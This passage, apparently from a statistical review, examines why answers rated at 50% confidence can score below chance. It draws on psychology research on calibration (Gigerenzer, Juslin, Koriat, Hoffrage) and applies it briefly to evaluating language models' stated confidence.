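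Rewordings do carry some information, because models don't always give the same answer to each version. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) gave models up to five paraphrases of each question, and the number of different answers grew as paraphrases were added. Rewordings are therefore useful for checking whether an answer depends on the wording, but they should not count as separate questions. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), which examines tests of social bias, runs 54 versions of each prompt 25 times and likewise treats all 1,350 outputs as dependent.

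### Response error raises the coin-flip bin

Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, model random error in the confidence people report when they answer two-choice questions on the half-range scale. In their model, each person has a well-calibrated inner confidence and reports that confidence plus a random error. If the sum is below 50%, they report 50%, and if it is above 100%, they report 100%.

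Errors at the ends of the scale can therefore only move reports toward the middle. Someone whose inner confidence is 50% cannot report less than 50%, but someone at 70% may report 50% by mistake. The coin-flip bin gains answers only from people who were more confident than they reported, and those answers are right more than half the time.

This example has 10,000 answers, each with a random error added to the inner confidence. Juslin and colleagues estimated the variance of the error at 0.02, a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. The spread of inner confidence comes from Merkle's *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, which assumes that many answers are either pure guesses or certain. People report confidence to the nearest 10%, so any sum below 55% becomes 50%.

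| Inner confidence | Answers | Reported as 50% | Of those, right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,000 | 1,914 | 957 |
| 60% | 1,000 | 362 | 217 |
| 70% | 1,000 | 144 | 101 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 39 | 31 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 7 | 6 |
| 100% | 3,000 | 2 | 2 |
| All | 10,000 | 2,468 | 1,314 |

The coin-flip bin is right 53% of the time, although over three quarters of its answers are pure guesses. People in Sun and colleagues' experiment were right on 54% of the answers they rated at 50%, so response error could also explain the 54%.

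Juslin and colleagues tested the model against a calibration curve from almost 40,000 responses collected in their laboratory. As the model predicts, answers given with 50% confidence were correct more than half the time, and answers given with 100% confidence were correct less than 100% of the time. They adjusted only the size of the error to fit the data, and the model's predictions were typically off by about 3 percentage points.

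Rounding is one source of response error in language models. Michael and colleagues tested life-expectancy estimates and found that GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 3 gave only rounded confidence numbers, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rounded 18% of the time. A model that rounds 54% to 50% adds an answer that is slightly more likely than not to be right to its coin-flip bin.

If a model picks the option it considers more likely and its inner confidence is calibrated, each of its answers has at least an even chance of being right. Random errors can sort these answers into the wrong bins, but however large the errors are, every bin's expected score is still at least one half.

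### Over- and underconfidence from the same data

Random error can still make a well-calibrated judge look overconfident. In psychology, studies of how people revise their opinions in light of evidence found that stated probabilities were too cautious, while calibration studies found that they were too extreme. These findings seemed to conflict, but Erev et al. (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, reanalyzed three studies and found both patterns in the same data. Which pattern appeared depended on how researchers grouped the judgments. Studies of opinion revision averaged the probabilities people stated for cases with the same objective probability, while calibration studies calculated how often people were right in cases with the same stated probability.

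Erev et al. then reproduced both patterns with a model in which only random error disturbs people's true judgments. The cause is regression to the mean: when two measures are imperfectly correlated, cases that are extreme on one tend to be less extreme on the other. In the example with 10,000 answers, those with an inner confidence of 100% are always right, but people report an average confidence of 94% for them, which looks like underconfidence. Yet answers people report at 100% are right 97% of the time, which looks like overconfidence.

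Regression to the mean raises accuracy in the coin-flip bin from 50% toward the accuracy of the whole test, which is 75% in the example. It could pull the bin below one half if the model's other answers were mostly wrong, as GPT-3.5's were on Sun and colleagues' questions. But then the noise would only be spreading low accuracy from those answers to the bin, and something else would have to explain why they were mostly wrong.

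If a model's inner confidence is calibrated, random error in the confidence it reports also brings the slope of accuracy against reported confidence below 1. GPT-4o and o1 had slopes well above 1 in Sun and colleagues' test, so random error alone can't explain those slopes.

Michael and colleagues consider regression the simplest explanation for the hard-easy effect, the pattern of more overconfidence on hard sets of questions and underconfidence on easy ones. Difficulty affects accuracy directly but confidence only loosely, so confidence falls less than accuracy as questions get harder. When models had to predict a person's age at death to within one year, their mean confidence was 34%, but their predictions had a 9.6% chance of being right. Merkle shows that some hard-easy effect is almost unavoidable, because even a perfectly calibrated judge has unlucky tests and looks overconfident on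 them. These arguments explain why confidence exceeds accuracy on hard questions, but not why accuracy on two-choice questions would fall below chance.

### What a lasting dip requires

Since response error can't produce the dip and sampling error fades as a test grows, a dip that keeps returning needs another source. Miller's way of writing a test score helps to locate it. The score on question i is

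sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ,

where sᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, xᵢ is the model's average score on that question over many attempts, and εᵢ is the luck of a single attempt. For the coin-flip bin, the attempts that matter are those the model rates at 50%. Luck averages out to zero, so the bin's expected accuracy is the average of the questions' own averages:

expected accuracy = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n.

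If the model's probability xᵢ of answering each question correctly is at least one half, its expected accuracy is too. Expected accuracy can fall below one half only if the model gets some questions wrong more often than right.

The same formula gives the share of such questions in a bin. Suppose the bin's expected accuracy is 40% and the model guesses on most of the questions. The remaining questions must make up a fifth of the bin if the model always gets them wrong, or two fifths if it gets them wrong three times out of four. Response error increases the share needed. If it has raised accuracy on the other questions to 53%, questions the model always gets wrong must make up about a quarter of the bin.

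Asking each question many times is a way to estimate xᵢ. If the model was guessing, each question's average will settle near one half, and so will the bin. But repetition doesn't remove luck in the choice of questions. A model that always gives the same answer to a question has an xᵢ of either 0 or 1, and a small test may happen to include too many zeros. Miller separates the two kinds of luck in a formula for the variance of a test score:

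variance = (variance of xᵢ between questions + average variance of εᵢ) / n.

Answering each question K times divides only the second term by K. In Miller's example, where the values of xᵢ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, endless repetition would remove only two thirds of the variance, and reducing the rest would require new questions.

One kind of random error, a slip in choosing the answer, can cause a lasting dip. Language models often pick each token at random according to its probability, so a model that gives "Suez" a probability of 90% and "Panama" 10% will write "Panama" one time in ten. If it then has to rate that answer on a scale from 50% to 100%, it may write 50% because the scale allows nothing lower. Suppose a bin contains 200 pure guesses, half of them right, and 100 slips, 10 of them right. The bin then has 110 right answers out of 300, or 37%, even though the model's token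 probabilities are well calibrated.

Researchers can check for slips by scoring the option with the highest token probability instead of the one the model wrote. If the dip disappears, slips were the cause. If it remains and also appears on new questions, the option the model favors must be wrong more often than right on some of them. Researchers would then need to explain how those questions got into the test and why the model favors the wrong answer.

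## Is human overconfidence produced by how the questions are chosen?

Psychologists argued through the 1990s about how misleading questions get into tests of people. Many experiments had found that people answering two-choice general knowledge questions are right less often than their confidence implies, and most explanations attributed this to a fault in thinking. One was that people pick an answer and then search their memory mainly for reasons to support it. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) argued instead, in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, that people judge the reliability of their own knowledge well, and that they look overconfident because quiz writers favor questions on which that knowledge fails.

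### From a cue to a confidence rating

Their theory describes how people answer such questions quickly. Suppose a West German student in the 1980s is asked whether Heidelberg or Bonn has more inhabitants. She first tries to recall the answer directly. If she remembers that Heidelberg has between 100,000 and 200,000 inhabitants and that Bonn has more than 290,000, she answers "Bonn" with 100% confidence. People can also use simple elimination at this stage. For example, someone who knows that Polish cars carry the letters PL can conclude that a P stands for Portugal rather than Poland. Memory is sometimes wrong, so some of these certain answers will be wrong.

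If the student can't recall the answer directly, she thinks of the two cities as members of a larger group, the reference class, such as all cities in Germany. She then looks for a cue, a fact that tends to go with size in that class. One cue is whether a city has a soccer team in the Bundesliga, the top German league. Gigerenzer and colleagues calculated this cue's validity for West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. It was 0.91, meaning that in pairs where only one city had a Bundesliga team, that city was larger 91% of the time.

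The student can use a cue only if she knows that one city has the feature and the other lacks it. For each city, she may know that it has a Bundesliga team, know that it doesn't, or not know. Only two of the nine possible combinations for a pair favor one city over the other. Neither Heidelberg nor Bonn had a team, so she would have to try other cues, such as whether a city is a state capital or has a short license-plate code. The theory assumes that she tries cues from the most valid to the least.

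She stops at the first cue that applies, chooses the city it points to and gives the cue's validity as her confidence. With the soccer cue, her confidence would be 91%. If no cue applies, she picks at random and reports 50%.

Under this last rule, answers in the coin-flip bin should be right about half the time, even on a test full of misleading items, because a random pick has an even chance of being right on any question. If the bin reliably scores lower, some hidden cue must be influencing people's choices without raising the confidence they report.

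### How selection makes a good judge look overconfident

The theory also assumes that people learn cue validities from experience and get them about right on average, so their confidence should match their accuracy on a representative sample of questions. For example, if the soccer cue gives the right answer in 91 of 100 randomly drawn pairs to which it applies, the student is 91% confident in each answer and gets 91 right.

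Now suppose a quiz writer keeps the nine pairs on which the cue fails, because the answers are surprising, and adds nine on which it works. The student is still 91% confident on these 18 questions, but she gets only half of them right. Her overconfidence has risen from zero to 41 points, although her knowledge and reasoning have not changed.

Gigerenzer and colleagues give the example of asking whether New York or Rome is farther north. Almost everyone wrongly picks New York, perhaps because Rome has milder winters. Comparing winters gives the right answer for Berlin and Rome, but that question is too easy to appear in many quizzes. When the researchers wrote, they knew of no published confidence study that had defined a reference class and drawn general knowledge questions from it at random.

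### The 1991 experiments

They ran two experiments of this kind at the University of Konstanz. In the first, 80 students answered a representative sample and a selected sample of two-choice questions. For the representative sample, the researchers randomly drew 25 of the 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants and asked which city was larger in each of the 300 possible pairs. The selected sample was 50 general knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first. The second experiment tested 97 new students on the same general knowledge questions and on 210 pairs from a new draw of 21 cities.

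| Experiment | Questions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Quiz questions | 66.7% | 52.9% | 13.8 points |
| First | Random city pairs | 70.8% | 71.7% | −0.9 points |
| Second | Quiz questions | 71.6% | 56.2% | 15.4 points |
| Second | Random city pairs | 78.1% | 75.3% | 2.8 points |

Average overconfidence almost vanished on the random pairs in both experiments. In the second experiment, 60 of the 97 students were still overconfident on the city pairs and 37 were underconfident, whereas 92 were overconfident on the quiz questions.

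The two sets of questions also differed in subject. To check whether this mattered, the researchers picked 50 of the 300 city questions that were as hard as the 50 quiz questions, judging by how many students got each one right. The students were about as overconfident on these 50 as on the quiz, even though they were calibrated on the full set of 300, so the change of subject can't explain the result. But the researchers picked the 50 for their difficulty, so this check can't separate the effect of selection from the effect of difficulty.

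The students seemed to know how hard quizzes are. In the first experiment, they estimated after every 50 questions how many they had answered correctly. Their estimates for the quiz were only about one answer too low on average, while their confidence in the individual answers was 14 points too high. For the city pairs, the estimates were about nine answers too low. Gigerenzer and colleagues attribute this to people using different reference classes for the two judgments. They judge a single answer by what they know about cities, and a total score by their past results on similar tests.

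People apparently seldom notice when a question misleads them. In the second experiment, 47 students had a confidence scale from 0 to 100%, with instructions to go below 50% if they thought, after choosing, that the other option would have been better. Twenty-two never did so. The group used such ratings for 1.1% of its answers, and about half of those came from one student.

### Quiz answers below one half

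In the first experiment, students were right on 56.3% of the 8,178 answers they gave with 50% confidence. That looks like ordinary response error, which raises accuracy at 50% confidence above one half when inner confidence is calibrated. But this figure combines both sets of questions, and six out of every seven answers in the experiment were about city pairs.

For the quiz questions alone, Gigerenzer and colleagues plot accuracy at every level of confidence but give numbers only for the top three bins. Their totals show that accuracy was below one half lower down the scale. In the 100% bin, accuracy was 72.4% for quiz questions, 90.8% for city pairs and 88.8% for both together, so about 560 of the 5,166 answers in that bin must have come from the quiz. About 406 of those were right. The 80 students gave 4,000 quiz answers in all, of which 2,116 were right. Of the roughly 3,440 quiz answers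 given with less than 100% confidence, then, 49.7% were right.

The two bins just below certainty scored higher than that, at 66.3% and 58.0%. The answers in the four lowest bins, which cover confidence from 50% to 80%, must therefore have been right less than half the time overall. If the quiz accounted for about the same share of answers in every bin, the accuracy across those four was 47% or 48%.

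This calculation doesn't show whether accuracy in the coin-flip bin was below one half. The theory can easily explain low accuracy at 60% or 70% confidence, because a cue with a validity of 0.7 can fail on most questions in a selected sample. Accuracy below one half is harder to explain at 50% confidence, because those answers are supposed to be random picks.

Random response error could explain why accuracy in the 50% bin falls below chance when the selected questions are misleading. Suppose the bin contains 500 random picks, half of them right, and 100 answers that people reported at 50% even though their inner confidence was 60% or 70%. On a representative sample, more than half of those 100 answers would be right, which would raise the bin's accuracy above 50%. On misleading questions, perhaps only 35 would be right, so the bin would have 285 right answers out of 600, or 47.5%.

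All 80 students answered the same 50 questions, so a few very misleading ones could have caused the shortfall of two or three points, and it might not appear on another quiz.

### Were the random questions just easier?

In *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*, Griffin and Tversky (1992) offered a simpler explanation of the 1991 results. Students got 72% of the city pairs right but only 53% of the quiz questions. Earlier studies had repeatedly found the hard-easy effect, in which people are more overconfident on harder questions, so the difference in difficulty alone might explain the difference in overconfidence.

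One test of the theory on harder questions used pairs of US states drawn at random. People had to say which state had the larger population, the higher voting rate or the higher level of education. Juslin and colleagues give people's accuracy on these topics as 68%, 51% and 49%, respectively. *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments* (Brenner, Koehler and colleagues, 1996) reports that people were overconfident on all three, and more so on the harder topics. On population, their mean confidence was 75%, 7 points above their accuracy.

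Random sampling did not remove overconfidence here. But the voting and education results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the confidence scale started at 50%. People who are right half the time will look overconfident on such a scale unless they give exactly 50% for every answer. The population result is stronger evidence, because people who are right 68% of the time could look either underconfident or overconfident.

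Brenner and colleagues also used 25 sets of results collected by Juslin, Olsson and Björkman, who were on the other side of the dispute. All 25 came from randomly sampled questions, and average confidence across them was well calibrated, as the theory predicts. But all five sets with an accuracy of 65% or less showed overconfidence, averaging 7 points, and all four with an accuracy above 78% showed underconfidence, averaging 5 points. Brenner and colleagues concluded that difficulty matters more than how researchers select the questions. They knew of no evidence that random sampling reduced overconfidence except through its effect on difficulty.

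Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, made the same case and cited studies that had found overconfidence in predictions of recessions, medical diagnoses and bridge games, where nobody can choose questions for their surprising answers. But forecasting had also provided evidence for the theory. Gigerenzer and colleagues cite a 1987 study by Ronis and Yates in which people were more accurate on general knowledge questions than on predictions of basketball games, yet also more overconfident on them, which is the opposite of what difficulty alone would have produced.

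The two sides also disagreed about whether overconfidence is an error at all. Gigerenzer and colleagues pointed out that, for many statisticians, probability applies only to long-run frequencies, so confidence in a single answer can't violate the rules of probability. Kahneman and Tversky replied that most experiments tell people to match their confidence to their expected accuracy. A patient whose surgeon is 99% confident of a full recovery may be justifiably upset to learn that the surgeon is right only 75% of the time when that confident.

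### Giving one cue too much weight

Question selection is only one of the causes of overconfidence that the theory allows. People could also misjudge how valid a cue is, and sampling questions at random would not correct that.

An experiment by Brenner and colleagues may be an example. They had 206 Stanford students rate themselves on three personality scales, such as extrovert to introvert, and answer 78 two-choice questions about their habits and preferred jobs. Another 39 students saw a personality profile and predicted the answers of people who fitted it. Their mean confidence was 72%, and they were right 60% of the time. In a version in Tel Aviv, with prizes for the most accurate students, mean confidence was 77% and accuracy was 57%.

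The students relied heavily on the profile. Their predictions for one profile correlated at 0.96 with a separate group's judgments of which answers were most typical of it, but at only 0.48 with the real answers. Estimates of how students in general would answer, made without any profile, correlated at 0.61 with the real answers. The predictors would therefore have done better to ignore the profile and estimate how students in general would answer.

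Brenner and colleagues chose these questions to cover a wide range of activities and attitudes, and did not draw them at random from a defined population, so selection may have contributed to the 12-point gap. But the correlations suggest that people misused the evidence, which would be genuine miscalibration.

### Comparing samples of equal difficulty

By 1998, researchers had run enough experiments to compare selected and representative samples of similar difficulty. Juslin and colleagues gathered results from 95 selected samples and 35 representative ones, all from two-choice general knowledge tests with confidence scales from 50% to 100%. They counted a sample as representative only if the study drew its questions at random from a defined population. Some samples in the selected group may therefore have been close to random, which would make the difference between the groups look smaller.

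| | Selected samples | Representative samples |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 73% | 73% |
| Accuracy | 64% | 72% |
| Overconfidence | 9 points | 1 point |
| Average gap, ignoring its direction | 10 points | 3 points |
| Overconfidence on hard samples, matched at 65% accuracy | 10 points | 5 points |

Mean confidence was the same in both groups, and only accuracy differed. Gigerenzer and colleagues' theory predicts this, because people apply the same cues to both kinds of question and don't notice that the cues work less well on one of them.

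To answer the objection about difficulty, Juslin and colleagues matched each representative sample that had an accuracy below 70% with the selected samples that had the same accuracy (bottom row). The 12 representative and 29 selected samples both averaged 65%. Overconfidence was twice as high in the selected samples (95% interval 8 to 12 points) as in the representative ones (3 to 7 points), and the intervals do not overlap. Brenner and colleagues had noted in 1996 that evidence of this kind was missing.

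The matching probably understates the difference. Representative samples averaged 72% accuracy, so some of those at 65% scored that low because they happened to include unusually hard questions, which itself creates overconfidence. The selected samples averaged 64%, so their matched group could reach 65% without an unusual draw. However, the samples came from different laboratories and topics, and 12 is a small number.

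### How much of the hard-easy effect is real?

The hard-easy effect also appeared within each group. For every 10-point drop in accuracy, overconfidence rose by 7.2 points in the selected samples and 5.3 points in the representative ones. Gigerenzer and colleagues' theory predicts no such rise in representative samples.

Juslin and colleagues argue that two statistical effects produce much of this slope. One is response error, which moves reported confidence away from the ends of the scale. The other is luck in which questions a test contains. Overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, so a plot of overconfidence against accuracy has accuracy on both axes. Bad luck that lowers accuracy by 5 points therefore also raises overconfidence by 5 points.

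Klayman, Soll and colleagues (1999), in *Overconfidence*, avoided this problem by splitting each test in two. They measured difficulty on one part and overconfidence on the other, so luck in one part could not affect both measurements. Juslin and colleagues report that no significant hard-easy effect remained across the eight topics in that study, and they then applied the method, with a correction for response error, to the 17 representative samples from their own laboratory.

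| Correction | Slope | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.63 | −0.94 to −0.32 |
| Response error | −0.41 | −0.72 to −0.10 |
| Split tests | −0.42 | −0.69 to −0.15 |
| Both | −0.20 | −0.47 to 0.07 |

With both corrections, the fitted line gives only 3 points of overconfidence on a test where people are right half the time. The remaining slope is not statistically significant, but its confidence interval includes −0.47, which would be a substantial hard-easy effect. The interval may also be too narrow, because Juslin and colleagues used each sample twice, swapping the roles of its two parts, so the 34 data points are not independent.

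Splitting the tests also has a side effect. It removes the false slope, but each part has fewer questions, so it measures difficulty less precisely, and imprecise measurement of difficulty flattens any real slope. Let β be the slope that perfect measurement would show. Let q be the variance that luck adds to accuracy on a full test, divided by the variance of true accuracy between tests. If the two parts are equal halves, and luck has little effect on mean confidence, then

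slope without splitting = (β − q) / (1 + q)

slope with splitting = β / (1 + 2q).

Substituting −0.63 and −0.42 gives q ≈ 0.17 and β ≈ −0.57. On this estimate, having accuracy on both axes explains only about 0.06 of the original slope, and splitting the tests also removed some of the real effect. Subtracting the 0.22 that Juslin and colleagues attribute to response error leaves a slope of about −0.35 instead of −0.20. The estimate is rough because both starting slopes are uncertain.

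The correction for response error has a different weakness. Juslin and colleagues' model assumes that people's inner confidence is calibrated, so it would count any real miscalibration as random error. The correction shows that calibrated people who report their confidence noisily could produce much of the hard-easy effect, but it doesn't establish that people are calibrated. Juslin and colleagues also advise caution because errors can accumulate when one correction is added to another.

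In one of their checks, which needs no correction, they plotted overconfidence against mean confidence, which luck in the choice of questions affects much less than it affects accuracy. Overconfidence in the representative samples was scattered around zero at every level of mean confidence, while in the selected samples it stayed fairly constant at a higher level.

Hoffrage (2011), in *Recognition judgments and the performance of the recognition heuristic*, reports another test of the effect, from experiments he ran around 1990. He drew random pairs from a list of 286 famous people and asked 100 students who was born earlier and who lived longer. The students got 74% of the birth questions right but only 57% of the lifespan questions. Their overconfidence was 3.3 points on the birth questions and 5.2 points on the lifespan questions. The slope of overconfidence against accuracy was therefore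 about −0.12, far flatter than the uncorrected slopes in the 2000 review.

### What the remaining five points allow each side to claim

Griffin and Tversky were right that random sampling doesn't remove overconfidence from hard questions. Overconfidence was still 5 points across the 12 hard representative samples, and the whole interval was above zero. The theory in its original form predicts no overconfidence on any representative sample, however hard, so it can't be the whole explanation.

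Defenders of the theory can reply that response error accounts for about half of the 5 points. Juslin and colleagues' model predicts that response error alone produces 6 points of overconfidence when people get 50% of the questions right, and between 2 and 3 points when they get 65% right. Bad luck in some of the 12 draws would account for a little more. A fault in thinking would then explain a few points at most, and possibly none.

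The same allowance for response error leaves 7 or 8 of the selected samples' 10 points of overconfidence unexplained. Difficulty can't explain why these samples showed more overconfidence than representative samples of equal accuracy. So on general knowledge quizzes, how researchers choose the questions appears to matter more than any bias in how people judge their answers.

Juslin and colleagues go further and find little or no support for such a bias in these data. They found no study that combined a representative sample, accuracy above 75% and significant overconfidence. But one of Hoffrage's early experiments comes close. When 56 students compared randomly drawn German cities, they were right 75.7% of the time and overconfident by 3.8 points on average, and 39 of them were overconfident. If each student were equally likely to be overconfident or underconfident, 39 or more would be overconfident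 in about one in 400 such experiments.

The same students were equally accurate on American cities, with 76.0% right, but underconfident by 3.7 points. Difficulty can't explain this difference because the two sets were equally hard, and a general tendency toward overconfidence would not become underconfidence when the country changed. The students were 7 points more confident about the cities they knew more about, but no more accurate.

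### Later evidence outside the standard quiz

The 2000 review covers only one kind of task, and an earlier review of the wider literature (Harvey, 1997) concluded that no single theory could account for all the influences on confidence. The choice of questions also doesn't easily explain some later findings. Sieck (2006) reports two experiments in which people became less overconfident when they evaluated each option independently. Evaluating options this way changes how people think about a question, and the result supports the idea that people fix on one option and neglect the other.

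People are also much more overconfident when they have to give a range than when they choose between two options. Moore and Healy describe studies that ask people, for example, to estimate the length of the Nile and give a range that is 90% likely to contain it. Such ranges contain the right answer less than half the time. Juslin and colleagues accept that overconfidence is greater in this format. They attribute most of the difference to the way random error affects ranges, and a smaller part to a real tendency to start from a best guess and not move far enough away from it.

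### A representative sample of which cities?

Kahneman and Tversky argued that there is a more basic problem, which is that subjects such as geography, politics or baseball have no agreed list of questions, so it is unclear what would count as a random sample. Questions about city populations partly avoid this problem because researchers can list all the cities, but they still have to decide which cities to include. Hoffrage found that this decision can create or remove overconfidence.

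He asked 60 Austrian students to compare the populations of American cities. Half of them saw pairs from the 75 cities with more than 200,000 people, and the other half saw pairs from the 32 cities with more than 400,000. In the groups whose pairs he drew without further restrictions, students with pairs from the longer list were right 72.3% of the time and underconfident by 1.6 points. Those with pairs from the shorter list were right 61.5% of the time and overconfident by 12.1 points. Each of these two groups had only ten students, but the difference was similar in the other groups.

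Both samples were random, and the second produced almost as much overconfidence as the 1991 quiz. Cities on the shorter list are closer together in rank, so the cues separate them less well. Yet the students were slightly more confident about the shorter list, probably because they had heard of a larger share of its cities. Cue validity can depend heavily on the cutoff. When Hoffrage raised the population cutoff for German cities from 100,000 to 300,000, the validity of one cue fell from 77% to 0%, and the others changed by about 10 points on average.

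Defenders of the theory could say that people's confidence is adapted to a broad range of cities, and that the 32 largest are a selected sample of that range. But they would then have to specify the range, or reference class, before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, they could attribute any overconfidence to the wrong choice of reference class. Gigerenzer and colleagues listed this as an open issue in 1991.

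### Low-confidence answers below chance on random pairs

Hoffrage's students also said which cities they had heard of, and their responses show how low-confidence answers can score below chance even when nobody chose misleading questions. In some pairs, a student knew one city by name only and had never heard of the other. The city with the familiar name was larger in 64% of these pairs, so recognition was a useful cue. Students chose the familiar city four times out of five.

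In the other 263 cases, the students chose the city they had never heard of. Their mean confidence in these answers was 54.9%, close to a coin flip, but only 39.2% were right. Choosing against a cue that is right 64% of the time would by itself give 36% accuracy, so whatever led them to the unfamiliar city helped very little.

Hoffrage grouped these 263 answers by what the students chose, not by how confident they were, so they don't form a coin-flip bin. Such a bin would mix them with other uncertain answers, some of which did better than chance. For example, when students had heard of neither city, they were right 56.5% of the time, with a mean confidence of 55.9%. The theory predicts random picks and 50% confidence for such pairs, so the students seem to have had some useful information even here. Accuracy in the mixed bin would fall below 50% only if the answers that went against a valid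 cue lowered it more than the better-than-chance answers raised it.

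## Why do some questions draw most people to the wrong answer?

Lima is farther east than Miami, because almost all of South America lies east of Miami. Many people think Lima is farther west, because it is on South America's Pacific coast and Miami is on the Atlantic side of North America. Asking which city is farther west is misleading because most of what comes to mind supports the wrong answer.

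The psychologist Asher Koriat built a theory of confidence on this idea, and it gives one possible explanation for how a coin-flip bin can score below chance. In his theory, people can feel torn between two answers and still choose the wrong one more often than not. Gigerenzer and colleagues' theory instead holds that people without a usable cue pick at random and are right half the time.

### Confidence from agreement

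In *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence*, Koriat (2012) assumes that each two-choice question has a pool of considerations, such as facts, images and hunches, each favoring one of the answers. A person samples a few, weighs them equally and picks the answer most of them favor. The more the sampled considerations agree, the more confident the person is. Agreement shows that the person would probably give the same answer again, but not that the answer is right.

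The theory also assumes that people with similar experience share much of the same pool. To check this, Koriat split 41 students who had answered the same 105 questions into two groups. The share of students choosing each answer correlated at 0.69 between the groups, and confidence in the more popular answers correlated at 0.89.

Koriat's examples mostly use samples of seven considerations. Students who had to write down reasons for and against each answer listed about three per question, and he assumes that other considerations were hard to put into words.

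Suppose 70% of the considerations in the pool favor the right answer. The chance that exactly four of seven considerations favor it is 35 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3³, or 23%. The chance that exactly three do is 10%. So of the people whose considerations split 4–3 in either direction, 70% choose the right answer. The table gives the same calculation for every split, and for a pool in which only 30% of the considerations favor the right answer.

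| Split of the seven considerations | Chance of this split | Accuracy, 70% pool | Accuracy, 30% pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–3 | 32% | 70% | 30% |
| 5–2 | 34% | 93% | 7% |
| 6–1 | 25% | 99% | 1% |
| 7–0 | 8% | 99.7% | 0.3% |
| All | 100% | 87% | 13% |

Each split is equally common with both pools, so people are equally confident on both questions. However, 87% of them answer the first question correctly and only 13% answer the second correctly. With the second pool, accuracy falls as confidence rises.

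If p is the share of the pool that favors the right answer and d is the margin of the split (1 for 4–3, 3 for 5–2 and so on), then

accuracy = pᵈ / (pᵈ + (1 − p)ᵈ).

For a 4–3 split, d is 1 and accuracy is p. People with this split are as unsure as a sample of seven allows, but their choices are not random. If the pool leans toward the wrong answer, they are right less than half the time.

The model also predicts that people who choose the less popular answer will be less confident. Koriat measures agreement as 1 − √(ab), where a and b are the shares of the sample favoring each answer. This measure runs from 0.5 for an even split to 1 for full agreement. For either pool in the table, agreement averages 0.61 for people who choose the majority's answer and 0.52 for people who choose the other answer.

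### Confidence follows the majority

The 41 students came from an earlier experiment, which Koriat (2008) describes in *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*. He had deliberately included many misleading questions. The students rated their confidence from 50% to 100%, and he then sorted the questions by whether at least 28 students had chosen the same answer.

| Questions | Number | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Correlation of confidence with accuracy |
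|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most students right | 35 | 77.8% | 80.6% | 0.47 |
| Students split | 57 | 65.0% | 52.6% | 0.04 |
| Most students wrong | 13 | 69.2% | 22.9% | −0.24 |

(The paper's text gives the first two percentages in the top row the other way round, but this order fits its description of the result as underconfidence and the averages for all 105 questions.)

The correlation is gamma, which compares each right answer with each wrong answer by the same student and ignores ties. A gamma of 0.47 means the right answer had the higher confidence in about 74% of these comparisons. On the questions that most students got wrong, the figure was only 38%. Students were more confident when they chose the majority's answer, whether or not it was right, a pattern that Koriat calls the consensuality principle.

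Students also chose right answers faster than wrong ones on questions most of them got right, and more slowly on questions most of them got wrong. They were more confident in their faster answers on both kinds of question, so relying on speed would also have made them more confident in wrong answers to misleading questions.

The pattern also appears outside trivia. In *Subjective Confidence in Perceptual Judgments*, Koriat (2011) showed 39 people 40 pairs of irregular lines and asked which line in each pair was longer. Most people were wrong on eight of the pairs, and on those pairs people were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. Each person judged every pair five times. When a person's answers varied, their confidence averaged 62.7% for the answer they gave more often and 59.0% for the other. This fits the idea that people draw a slightly different sample of considerations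 each time, although Koriat didn't observe the considerations directly.

### Sixteen experiments and a U-shaped curve

*When Reality Is Out of Focus* (Koriat, 2018) brings together 16 experiments on general knowledge, perception, memory and predictions of other people's choices. In all of them, people were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones on ordinary items, and the reverse was true on misleading items.

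In the 11 experiments from his own laboratory, Koriat sorted the items after seeing the answers. In the other five, researchers had decided in advance which items would mislead people, so sorting by the results can't explain the pattern there. One of those five tested memory for sentences. People who had read that a hungry python caught a mouse might later be asked whether they had read that it ate the mouse.

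Two of the five do not clearly fit the majority rule. They tested whether people would falsely remember words closely related to those on a list. People were right on 56% or 57% of these words on average, yet they were more confident when they were wrong. Some of the words may have fooled most people even though the average was above 50%.

Koriat then gave 120 students five kinds of two-choice task, including general knowledge, geography and comparisons of shapes. He analyzed 62 ordinary items, which most students got right, and 62 misleading items, which most got wrong. Accuracy was 68.6% on the ordinary items and 31.0% on the misleading ones, but mean confidence was almost the same, at 70.0% and 69.8%.

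He plotted confidence against the share of students who were right and found a U-shaped curve. Confidence was lowest on items that about half of the students got right, and it rose as that share moved toward 0% or 100%. A U-shaped trend accounted for 69.7% of the variance in confidence across ten levels of accuracy, compared with 7.7% for a straight line.

### Which misleading questions lower the coin-flip bin?

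The U-shape is a problem for the idea that misleading questions explain below-chance scores on questions rated as coin flips. Strongly misleading questions produce confident errors, so they should mainly lower accuracy in the high-confidence bins. In the 2008 experiment, students were more confident on the misleading questions than on the ones that split their answers. On the questions they were least confident about, their accuracy was 52.6%, slightly above chance.

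The model can still produce a low coin-flip bin if the misleading questions are only weakly misleading. Consider two tests of 100 questions. In both, 60 questions have pools in which 90% of the considerations favor the right answer. In the other 40, that share is 40% on the first test and 10% on the second. These are the expected results for someone who samples seven considerations per question:

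| Split | Answers, weakly misleading test | Accuracy | Answers, strongly misleading test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–3 | 21 | 44% | 3 | 58% |
| 5–2 | 21 | 50% | 12 | 60% |
| 6–1 | 28 | 81% | 37 | 60% |
| 7–0 | 30 | 96% | 48 | 60% |
| All | 100 | 71% | 100 | 60% |

On the weakly misleading test, accuracy is below chance only for the least confident answers, those with a 4–3 split, and rises with every step in confidence. The 60 ordinary questions rarely produce a 4–3 split, so most answers with that split come from the misleading questions. On the strongly misleading test, hardly any answers have a 4–3 split, and accuracy is only 60% even when all seven considerations agree.

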